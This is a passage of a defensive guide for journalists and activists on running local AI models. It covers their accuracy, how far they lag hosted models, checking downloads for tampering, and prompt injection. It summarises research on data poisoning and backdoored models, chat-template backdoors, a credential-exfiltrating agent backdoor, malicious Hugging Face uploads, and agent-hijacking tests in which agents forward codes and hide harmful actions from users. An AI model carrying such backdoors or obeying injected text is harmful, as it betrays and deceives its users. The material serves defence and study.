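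Merging the reports into a final brief added new errors. Qwen was the most reliable model in the individual reports, but it introduced two severe fabrications and one invalid citation when it combined the golf-course reports. No later stage corrects mistakes, so a fabricated claim in an early report also carries through to the brief. A cautious reporter would read the separate reports and use the brief as an index to them.

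The four measures don't count what the search missed. The researchers noticed that the models concentrated on building plans and permits in the golf-course files and overlooked other material that might have been valuable. For someone looking for a story, missing such material may be worse than an invented claim, which an editor can catch. But Qwen and GPT-OSS reliably reported when a search found nothing, and the models often read figures correctly from badly scanned tables.

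The study ran each model only once or twice, and small models' results vary from run to run. All three models date from 2025, and Qwen 3.8 27B would probably do better. Hagar and colleagues tell newsrooms to test extensively on their own kinds of documents, which seems right given how differently GPT-OSS behaved on two collections.

### Finding the privileged sentences

Lawyers and public bodies often have to find the sensitive sentences in a file before they release it. Larooij and Graus (2026) tested a local model on one such task in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold "deliberative" material, meaning opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. The test set was 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers, of which experts had marked 1,291 as always deliberative.

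The researchers compared Qwen 3.5 9B, running on one 24 GB graphics card, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap hosted model from Google. With a one-line question, Gemini found 81% of the deliberative sentences and Qwen found 46%. The researchers then explained the legal test in the prompt, made the model reason through it in steps, and added five examples of sentences that the plain prompt had got wrong. Qwen's share rose to 80%, while Gemini's fell to 76%. Having several copies of Qwen review one another's answers worked worse than the one-line question, and the simplest version of that found only 40%.

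With careful prompting, the local model, Qwen, came very close to the hosted one, Gemini, though it still trailed by 75% to 83% on the hardest batch of documents. Neither was good enough to work alone. At its best setting, Qwen missed about 260 deliberative sentences and wrongly flagged about 870 others, and Gemini's best figures were almost the same. An older kind of text classifier that other researchers had trained on these papers found fewer of the sentences (71%) but raised far fewer false alarms. A lawyer could use Qwen to decide which pages to read first, but would still have to read the unflagged pages before handing them over.

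Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a weak model to compare against, since much stronger hosted models exist. The models received each sentence on its own, while a human reviewer would see the whole document.

### Transcription, translation and less-resourced languages

A modest laptop can handle transcription well. The largest version of Whisper, an open-weight speech model that OpenAI released in 2022, has only about 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 3 GB even at 16 bits. Many offline transcription programs use Whisper. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a newer option, Gemma 4 12B, which takes audio directly and needs a laptop with 16 GB of memory. It could both transcribe an interview and summarise it.

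Transcription models can add words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, and more when speakers paused for a long time, as frightened sources often do. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or false personal details. Reporters should check every quotation against the recording, which takes much less time than typing up the whole interview.

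Models perform worse in languages that were rare in their training data, and many activists work in those languages. About two-thirds of Whisper's training audio was English, and its error rate tends to rise as a language's share of the data shrinks. Its list of roughly 100 languages includes Tibetan but not Uyghur or Kurdish. Google's TranslateGemma covers 55 languages. Meta's older NLLB-200 covers about 200, including Uyghur, though that doesn't guarantee good translations.

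Running a model locally worsens its performance in poorly covered languages in two ways. Text in these languages usually breaks into more tokens per word, so it fills the context sooner and takes longer to process. Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere also found in 2024 that quantization does the most damage in languages with non-Latin scripts, and that automatic scoring underestimated this damage. Hosted models are also weaker in these languages, but the largest ones generally handle them better.

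A bad translation is hard to notice because the English may read smoothly even when it is wrong, and the person who needs it can't read the original. The safest use is to let the model pick out which of 500 pages look important and have a trusted speaker of the language read those. An organisation that plans to rely on local translation needs such a speaker anyway to mark the test described below.

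### How far local models trail hosted ones

Recent estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones range from about three to eight months.

The highest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, which it estimated from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks. It models the chance of success as σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that gives 50% when the two are equal and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

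On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek had left out, including two that developers can't easily train for because they aren't public. On a test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known set of difficult science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. The gap therefore depends heavily on the work, and is much larger for long, unfamiliar jobs than for questions with short answers.

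Later estimates are mostly lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking and computer defence. The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It found that a public hosted model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to organisations that can't or won't use Chinese models. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

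A reporter's laptop can't run these models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 1,400 GB of memory, which would take three of Apple's largest machines. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a little over half the size of Kimi K3, and CAISI ran it on data-centre chips.

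Models that fit on a laptop or a single graphics card trail by more. In August 2025 Epoch AI put the lag for models that run on one top gaming card at 6 to 12 months, and warned that it might be longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Epoch's newer index allows a rough check. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which takes up about 18 GB at 4 bits, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind on release day. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158.2, about 13 points above the small model and a wider gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The small model's score is uncertain by several points either way, but a lag of about a year seems a fair estimate.

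Small models also vary widely in quality. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen 3.8 27B a score of 52 in August 2026, using a slightly different version of its index from the one used for the laptop scores above. The median for open-weight models of similar size was 9. Someone who downloads the model recommended in a two-year-old tutorial will get much worse results than necessary. These scores don't measure a model's political bias or how easily a hostile document can manipulate it.

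Being a year behind hosted models matters little for summarising a memo, which the hosted models of 2025 already did well. It matters more when a local model has to work through many steps by itself, though the user can sometimes make up part of the difference by breaking the job into pieces. Risky Business' *Mythos on your desk?* (2026) reports an experiment by the security researcher Karsten Nohl, who had local models on ordinary hardware read confidential source code for flaws while hosted models directed them. The results were comparable to those of leading hosted models reading the code directly. But the hosted models also sorted the findings and wrote the reports. A reporter couldn't use this arrangement on a leaked memo, because the findings sent to the hosted models would reveal what the memo says.

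### A test before any real use

Published scores can narrow the choice to two or three models. After that, the only way to find out whether one can do the job is to try it on non-confidential documents whose contents the user already knows.

1. Collect 20 or 30 public documents that resemble the confidential ones in type, length, language and scan quality, such as old court filings or released government records. Avoid famous ones, because the model may know the answers from its training.
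2. Write the questions and the correct answers before running anything. Ask about some facts near the end of the longest documents, which shows whether the runtime is cutting them off. Include several questions that the documents don't answer.
3. Use the same computer, model file and settings as for the real work, and run everything three times, because the answers will vary.
4. Count missed facts, invented facts and wrong citations separately. A single accuracy figure can hide the kind of error that does the most harm.
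5. Record the time, including the time spent checking, and compare it with doing the job by hand.
6. Give the same documents to a good hosted model. They aren't secret, so this is safe, and it shows how much accuracy the user gives up by working locally.

The user should decide in advance how many errors are acceptable for the job. A model that misses one relevant document in ten may be good enough for finding leads in leaked files that nobody would otherwise read, but not for deciding which pages a lawyer can release.

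A model that makes no errors in n independent checks could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 checks and 1% for 300. The limit is somewhat higher when the questions are about the same document, because they aren't fully independent. So it helps to keep checking random samples of the real work, as HRDAG does with its police records.

If the model fails the test, the easiest thing to change is the prompt. Better instructions and a few worked examples raised the score of Larooij and Graus's local model from 46% to 80%. The examples should come from documents outside the test set, or the second score will be too high. After that, the user can try a less heavily quantized file, a larger model, or a narrower job, such as finding the relevant pages without summarising them. The test set is worth keeping, because an update to the model or the runtime can change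 the results.

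## Checking that the model and software have not been tampered with

A model can pass that test even if somebody has tampered with it, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. A reporter who runs a downloaded model relies on the developer who trained it, the site that hosts it, the makers of the runtime and, usually, a volunteer who compressed it. Any of them could make a harmful change or pass on somebody else's.

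Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with code from tampering with weights. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files that runs when the user loads the model, or train a backdoor into the weights. Malware scanners look for malicious code but can't detect a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers. Malicious code can steal every document on the laptop, whereas a backdoored model without tools or a network connection can only write misleading text.

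### The developer's training

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. AI companies collect much of that data from the public web, so an attacker can plant text there without breaking into the company. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

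In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

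This doesn't mean that anyone with 250 web pages can make a commercial model spy on its users. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. Many models that people now download are much larger than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when the researchers kept training on clean text. They also got an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger phrase, but they did this by poisoning its fine-tuning data, and it is less clear how an outsider would gain access to that data.

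*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a less secret aim, making a model prefer one name over another by planting slanted public discussions in its training data. When one token in a thousand was poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 74% of the time, compared with 55% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed most of the effect. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. This is mildly reassuring, but even those two had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

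A model's developer, or a dishonest employee, has far more control over it than somebody posting on forums. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that publishing everything doesn't solve this. Outsiders can often rebuild a program from its published source code and compare the two copies bit by bit. They can't check a model this way because training it twice on the same data gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to retrain it anyway. Users of a fully open model such as OLMo or Apertus therefore still have to trust that the published data produced the published weights.

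Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors in finished models. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that implanted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of those examples, then ranks the phrases in them by how much they behave like triggers. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 20%. The scanner also works best on backdoors that always give the same output, so it may be less reliable on one that slants summaries, because the wording would differ each time.

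In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers without seeing the training data. Their best method was to try about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and count how often each produced the suspect behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but they had put the trigger on the list themselves and knew which behaviour to look for.

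Some of their backdoors had no trigger phrase at all. One group of models criticised Elon Musk whenever a question concerned him, in 55% to 100% of answers depending on the model, and behaved normally on other subjects. A model that did this to an opposition politician could slant a reporter's summaries, and searching for odd phrases would never reveal it. (The political bias that models pick up from ordinary training is a separate problem.)

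Two other methods have similar limits. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested by reading the weights without running the model. However, the tests used two small models, and an attacker who knows the method can train a model to evade it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to the trigger of a known backdoor, but none of them activated it.

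These tools are all for specialists. A freelance reporter's main defences against a poisoned model are choosing a developer with a reputation to lose and limiting what the model can do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned to send out login credentials whenever its system date fell in 2026, while giving the user its usual answer. That backdoor cannot send credentials out if the model has no tools to call and no network access.

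### The published weights

Users can compare checksums to check whether their copy of the weights is identical to the one the developer published. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The usual kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing one byte gives a completely different code, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same code.

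Suppose a developer publishes a file that contains only the word "hello" and lists its checksum. A user downloads the file, and their own computer calculates the checksum again:

```
Listed:      2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Calculated:  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

The codes differ, so this is not the file the developer published. Here, somebody changed the "h" to a capital. The check works the same way for a 17 GB model but takes a little longer.

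The user should compare all 64 characters of the two codes, for example by pasting one above the other in a text document. Comparing only the first few is not safe. Eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible values, and an attacker with a good graphics card can try that many slightly different files in seconds until one matches those eight.

Hugging Face lists a checksum on the page of each large file, calculated from the uploaded file. An impostor's file will therefore match the checksum on the impostor's page. A match proves only that the user has the file the page describes. If the page belongs to the real developer, the file is the one the developer published, but the user can't learn from the match what the developer trained into it.

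Attackers can also break into the site. In July 2026 Hugging Face confirmed an attack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*). Whether or not those intruders touched any model files, someone with enough access could replace both a file and its listed checksum. To detect this, the user needs the checksum from another source, such as the developer's own website or a colleague who downloaded the file months earlier.

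A digital signature would offer better protection. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. A hacker who controls the download site can't forge the signature without the secret key, but the user still has to get the right public key from a trustworthy place. Windows and macOS do much of this checking automatically for programs, but signed models are uncommon.

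### Repackaged copies

Developers typically publish full-precision weights, which are too big for most laptops. Volunteers shrink them by reducing their precision (quantization) and upload them as GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio use. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories (project pages) on Hugging Face in April 2026 and noted that people redistribute these files without signatures.

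Quantizing changes nearly all the numbers in a model file, so a copy quantized by a volunteer cannot match the developer's checksum. The user can confirm that they have the file the volunteer published, but not that the volunteer started from the real weights and added nothing. Some developers, including Alibaba for several Qwen models, publish their own GGUF files, so the user doesn't have to rely on a volunteer.

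Some uploaders are impostors. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, whose name would appeal to anyone with confidential files. The fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). It was among Hugging Face's top trending projects, with 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes the finding that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", so popularity is a poor sign of safety.

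In October, another security firm, Pluto Security, found large numbers of fake copies of models. One of the most popular fakes contained no model and served only the attacker, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The headline describes people who wanted to run Qwen2 and ended up mining cryptocurrency.

A volunteer can also spread a bad model unknowingly. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that behaved well at full precision and badly after quantization. This is possible because quantization rounds many slightly different numbers to the same value, so an attacker can change the original without changing the compressed copy. They tested this on three models and nine common GGUF types. The quantized versions wrote insecure code more often than the originals by 88.7 percentage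 points, inserted chosen content into answers more often by 85.0 points, and refused harmless requests more often by 30.1 points.

A checksum can't catch harmful behaviour that appears only in the quantized version of a model, because each file is exactly what its uploader published. Testing the full-precision model on a server won't reveal it either. The acceptance test runs on the quantized file itself, but it will only catch behaviour that it happens to trigger.

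### File formats and chat templates

A model file's format determines whether opening it can run a program.

| Format | Common file endings | What it holds | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | .pt, .pth, .bin, .ckpt, .pkl | Instructions for rebuilding saved data | Yes, by design |
| Safetensors | .safetensors | Numbers, with a short description of them | No |
| GGUF | .gguf | Numbers, settings and usually a chat template | Not by design, but the template shapes every prompt |

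Attackers have uploaded many malicious pickle files. Hugging Face scans for them using lists of permitted and forbidden operations, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete. Ordinary users have no reason to open a pickle file when a safetensors or GGUF version exists.

A safe format doesn't make the whole download safe, because a repository can also contain scripts. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a credential-stealing program disguised as a Llama model. Its settings file pointed to the attacker's code, which ran before any weights loaded if the user had switched on an option to trust remote code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the same account uploaded a model with no weights five hours later, and that Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The site disabled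 all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

GGUF files avoid that problem but usually carry a chat template, a small script that the runtime applies to every conversation. It marks which words come from the user and which from the model, and it can add text that the user never sees. Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide instructions in the template without changing the weights. These take effect only when the user's message contains a phrase the attacker chose, and the model treats them as instructions from whoever set it up.

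Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families in four runtimes. With the trigger phrase, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and without it accuracy did not measurably change. The altered templates also got models to include the attacker's web links in their answers more than 80% of the time. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the doctored files the researchers uploaded. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio before publishing, but neither had committed to a fix when the study came out.

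Criminals have since used the technique. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two came from an account called Mir2k, which had added a Windows remote-control program to the end of the model files, past the part that runtimes read. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker changed the chat template days after the upload, so that the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. Anyone who had checked the template before 26 November would have found nothing wrong. The other three, from a different account, were designed to make AI coding agents download and run a script whenever the user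 typed "What is".

These attacks needed a person, or an agent with access to the command line, to run the command. A reporter who read the model's answers without running any commands from them would not have infected the computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but that a copy was still available through Ollama on 28 November.

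Templates are readable text, so users can compare them. Hugging Face shows a GGUF file's template among its details, and the developer's page has the official version. Templates can run to hundreds of lines, and the attack by Fogel and colleagues needed fewer than ten extra ones, so it is better to use a comparison tool (Microsoft Word has one) than to read both versions by eye. People adapt templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, but a careful attacker can disguise the added lines. For a non-specialist, the simplest rule is to use another copy if the uploader hasn't explained the difference.

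### The runtime

The runtime deserves the most careful check, because it is an ordinary program that reads every document the user gives it and can normally use the internet. A doctored runtime could send out a leaked memo while the genuine model summarises it correctly, so the user could not tell from the summary that the memo had been sent.

Ordinary software has better protection than models do. Many runtimes publish checksums for each release, and Windows and macOS warn users about programs that lack a recognised signature. Users lose the protection of that warning if they click past it because a tutorial says it's normal. The source code of llama.cpp and Ollama is public, so outsiders can look for malicious changes. LM Studio's main program is closed source, so its users rely more on the company.

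Blocking the runtime's network access limits the damage if these checks fail. University Hospital Bonn did this for a local model that handles patients' records, because local hosting alone doesn't rule out leaks if an attacker has compromised the software (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026, *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*). The hospital's system blocks outgoing connections, tests that the block works, and shuts components down if a forbidden route opens. It detected no outside connections during a one-week trial with 22 radiologists. A reporter can get much of the benefit by keeping the computer offline. Security flaws discovered in the runtime after the download are a separate problem, which updates address.

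### The copy on the disk

A file can also change after it passes the check, if an update replaces it, a disk fault damages it, or somebody with access to the laptop swaps it. Users who keep the checksum on paper or on another device can repeat the comparison later. If the file no longer matches and they haven't installed an update, they should find out why before using the model.

Malware that controls the computer can fake the checksum, so a user who suspects an infection should calculate it on a different computer. But an attacker with that much control can already read the documents and has little reason to alter the model.

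### How likely tampering is

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker using a backdoored model against a journalist, lawyer or activist. None of the investigations of spyware, phishing and seized devices described earlier involved such a model. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because forensic laboratories mostly examine phones, and a backdoored model would leave no malware for them to find. If a backdoored model left a minister's name out of a summary, the reader would probably take it for an ordinary mistake by a small model.

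Doctored versions of ordinary software are well documented beyond the Uyghur text editor. Citizen Lab also describes four Android surveillance tools, found by the security company Lookout, that attackers hid in working apps for Uyghur users, including keyboards and news and religious apps. It lists a 2023 attack through Tibetan language software as well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned Uyghur, Tibetan and Taiwanese communities about malware inside legitimate apps. A government that can persuade somebody to install a program has little reason to train a backdoor into a model, because the program gives it the documents directly.

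Most malicious models found so far seem designed to get money, passwords or control of whatever computer they reach. They are also rare. Düzgün found five among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. But the scan checked for hidden programs and altered templates, and couldn't rule out backdoors in the weights.

All five malicious models had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, meaning that their refusals had supposedly been removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models with such labels on the site in July. If there were about as many in November, roughly one in 1,300 was malicious, about 35 times the rate for GGUF repositories as a whole. Reporters who cover torture or extremism may have good reasons to want such a model, but they should be especially careful about where they get it.

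For most users, a fake download page or an installer that has been tampered with is a more realistic danger than a poisoned model from a major developer. Finding the right download page and refusing to run unexpected code are the most important checks, and also the easiest.

### A checking procedure

This works for one person with an ordinary laptop and a colleague on the phone.

1. Start at the developer's own website and follow its link to the model's download page. Don't use a link from an email, a message or an advert, and don't pick the first search result on the hosting site. Check the account name letter by letter.
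2. Choose the developer's own quantized file if there is one. Otherwise look for an uploader that the developer or the runtime's makers recommend. Ignore download counts and likes.
3. Accept only GGUF or safetensors files. Stop if the instructions ask for a separate script or for permission to run remote code.
4. Copy the file's full SHA-256 checksum from the page, and note the date and the version.
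5. Ask a second person to find the same page on another connection, such as mobile data or a network in another country. They should start from the developer's website, not from a link the first person sends. Have them read the checksum aloud over a call. This catches a fake page or a tampered connection that affects only one of them.
6. Look for a third copy of the checksum that doesn't come from the hosting site, in case somebody has broken into the site itself. The developer's website may list one, or a colleague may have an older download of the same version.
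7. Download the file and calculate its checksum. On a Mac, open Terminal and type `shasum -a 256` followed by a space and the file's name. On Windows, open Command Prompt and type `certutil -hashfile`, the file's name and `SHA256`. On Linux, use `sha256sum` and the file's name. Compare all 64 characters with the ones from steps 4 to 6.
8. For a GGUF file, compare its chat template with the official one.
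9. Repeat steps 1 and 4 to 7 for the runtime, using its makers' website and the checksum for the installer. If the operating system warns about the installer, don't click past the warning. Ask the makers or a security trainer first.
10. Disconnect the computer from the internet and run the acceptance test. Add some public documents about the people and organisations the work concerns, and check whether the model leaves out or disparages any of them.
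11. Write down the checksums and keep them away from the laptop. Never run a command because a model's answer suggests it.

If a checksum doesn't match, the most likely cause is an incomplete download or a newer version of the file. The user should delete the file, check the version, and download it again. If the second copy also fails, they should not open it. It may be evidence that somebody is targeting them, so they should keep it on a USB stick and contact a group that investigates attacks on civil society, such as Access Now's Digital Security Helpline.

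## Weaker safety tuning and hostile documents

A matching checksum shows that the model on the laptop is the one its developer released, but that model can still do harm if somebody sends its user a document written to manipulate the model. Journalists, lawyers and activists often open files from strangers, some of whom work for the people being investigated or sued.

Warnings about open-weight models often don't distinguish manipulation by users from manipulation through hostile documents. The CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, for example, could refer to either. Someone deciding whether to run a model on their own laptop should care mostly about the documents.

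### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If a reporter is the only user, a local model that is easy to jailbreak poses almost no risk to them. Criminals can download the same model and may harm other people with it, but that is a question for governments and developers.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in a file, email or web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. If the model is an agent and the instructions make it do something harmful, such as sending out private files, researchers call this agent hijacking.

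Prompt injection works because a model receives everything as one stream of text. The runtime adds markers that show which words came from the user, and training teaches the model to use them, but nothing guarantees that it will. Pasting a memo into a chat window makes this worse, because the memo usually becomes part of the reporter's own message, with no marker to show that somebody else wrote it.

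A model can be good at resisting one kind of attack and bad at resisting the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, covers tests of both on a range of open-weight models, including Reflection's own model, Beam. The refusal tests used human-written conversations about 15 kinds of harm, such as fraud, violence and hacking. In the hijacking tests, the models worked as agents on everyday jobs. Each of the 949 attacks used a planted message, for instance in an email, that posed as the user and asked the agent to do something else first, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address.

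| Model | Harmful requests it refused or redirected (average of 15 categories) | Attacks that hijacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 89% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84% | 32.5% |
| Inkling 1T | 79% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46% | 17.9% |

GPT-OSS 120B refused most harmful requests, yet a third of the attacks hijacked it. Almost none of Reflection's attacks hijacked Kimi K3, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking when the testers asked. A reporter who chose between these two models by their refusal scores would pick the one that is easier to hijack.

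Reflection used one fixed attack, so 0.0% means only that this attack failed. The rates also depend on the tasks. A model called Muse Glimmer had a rate of 3% in this test and 17% in a second one with different tasks.

GPT-OSS 120B and a heavily compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash are the two models in the table that can run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory, and both were fairly easy to hijack. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, because Inkling 1T, one of the largest models, did worst, and DeepSeek's next version of Flash resisted every attack. The developer's training against injection probably matters more. None of the tests in this section covered the models of 12 to 30 billion parameters that most people can run, so it isn't safe to assume that a small model is as hard to hijack as its larger relatives.

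Compression didn't weaken refusals, at least for Beam. The 4-bit version refused or redirected 88.5% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the full version. That comparison didn't cover hijacking.

### The US government's tests

Much of the bad reputation of Chinese open-weight models comes from tests CAISI published in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI ran agents in a simulated environment and used malicious instructions to try to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. TechRepublic's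 *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using the company's online service, so the results apply to the models people download.

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This gap got more attention than the hijacking result, but it matters less to a reporter working alone.

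The announcement was also political. In it, the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates", and it coincided with a government campaign against relying on Chinese technology. But a twelvefold difference is too large to attribute to presentation, and CAISI's next results were more favorable to a Chinese model.

In July 2026 CAISI tested an agent running the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in a simulated office, planting attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It used 31 publicly known attacks and four attacker goals. For each model and each combination of location and goal, CAISI first found the most effective attack on a separate set of examples, as a competent attacker would, then used that attack in the real test. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

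CAISI then used software that repeatedly writes new attacks and adapts them to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but fewer than the closed American models. This test covered only one attacker goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models.

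GLM-5.2 is too big to run on a laptop, so these results are mostly useful to newsrooms with a server. But they show that a 2025 warning about Chinese models may be wrong about the ones people download now.

The tailored attacks are the better guide for anyone who expects a capable enemy. CAISI has argued since its first hijacking experiments that tests must adapt to the model and allow repeated attempts. Open weights give an attacker an advantage. A security service that learns which model a newsroom uses can download it and test a poisoned document on it thousands of times without any company being able to notice, whereas attempts against a hosted model go to the company that runs it.

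### Hosted models also obey hostile text

The best evidence that hosted services can be hijacked too comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once.

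Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are hosted models, and a newsroom would have paid to use the worst performer. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

Open-weight models were generally weaker, though. When the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model, the attacks worked 53% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the strongest models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others.

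Attackers in the competition could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas someone emailing a PDF to a reporter has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The models tested also date from 2025.

A 0.5% success rate is still a risk because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but tests of Beam followed a similar pattern. Gray Swan let an automated attacker try up to 200 times per scenario. Few hijacking attempts worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

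### A poisoned PDF

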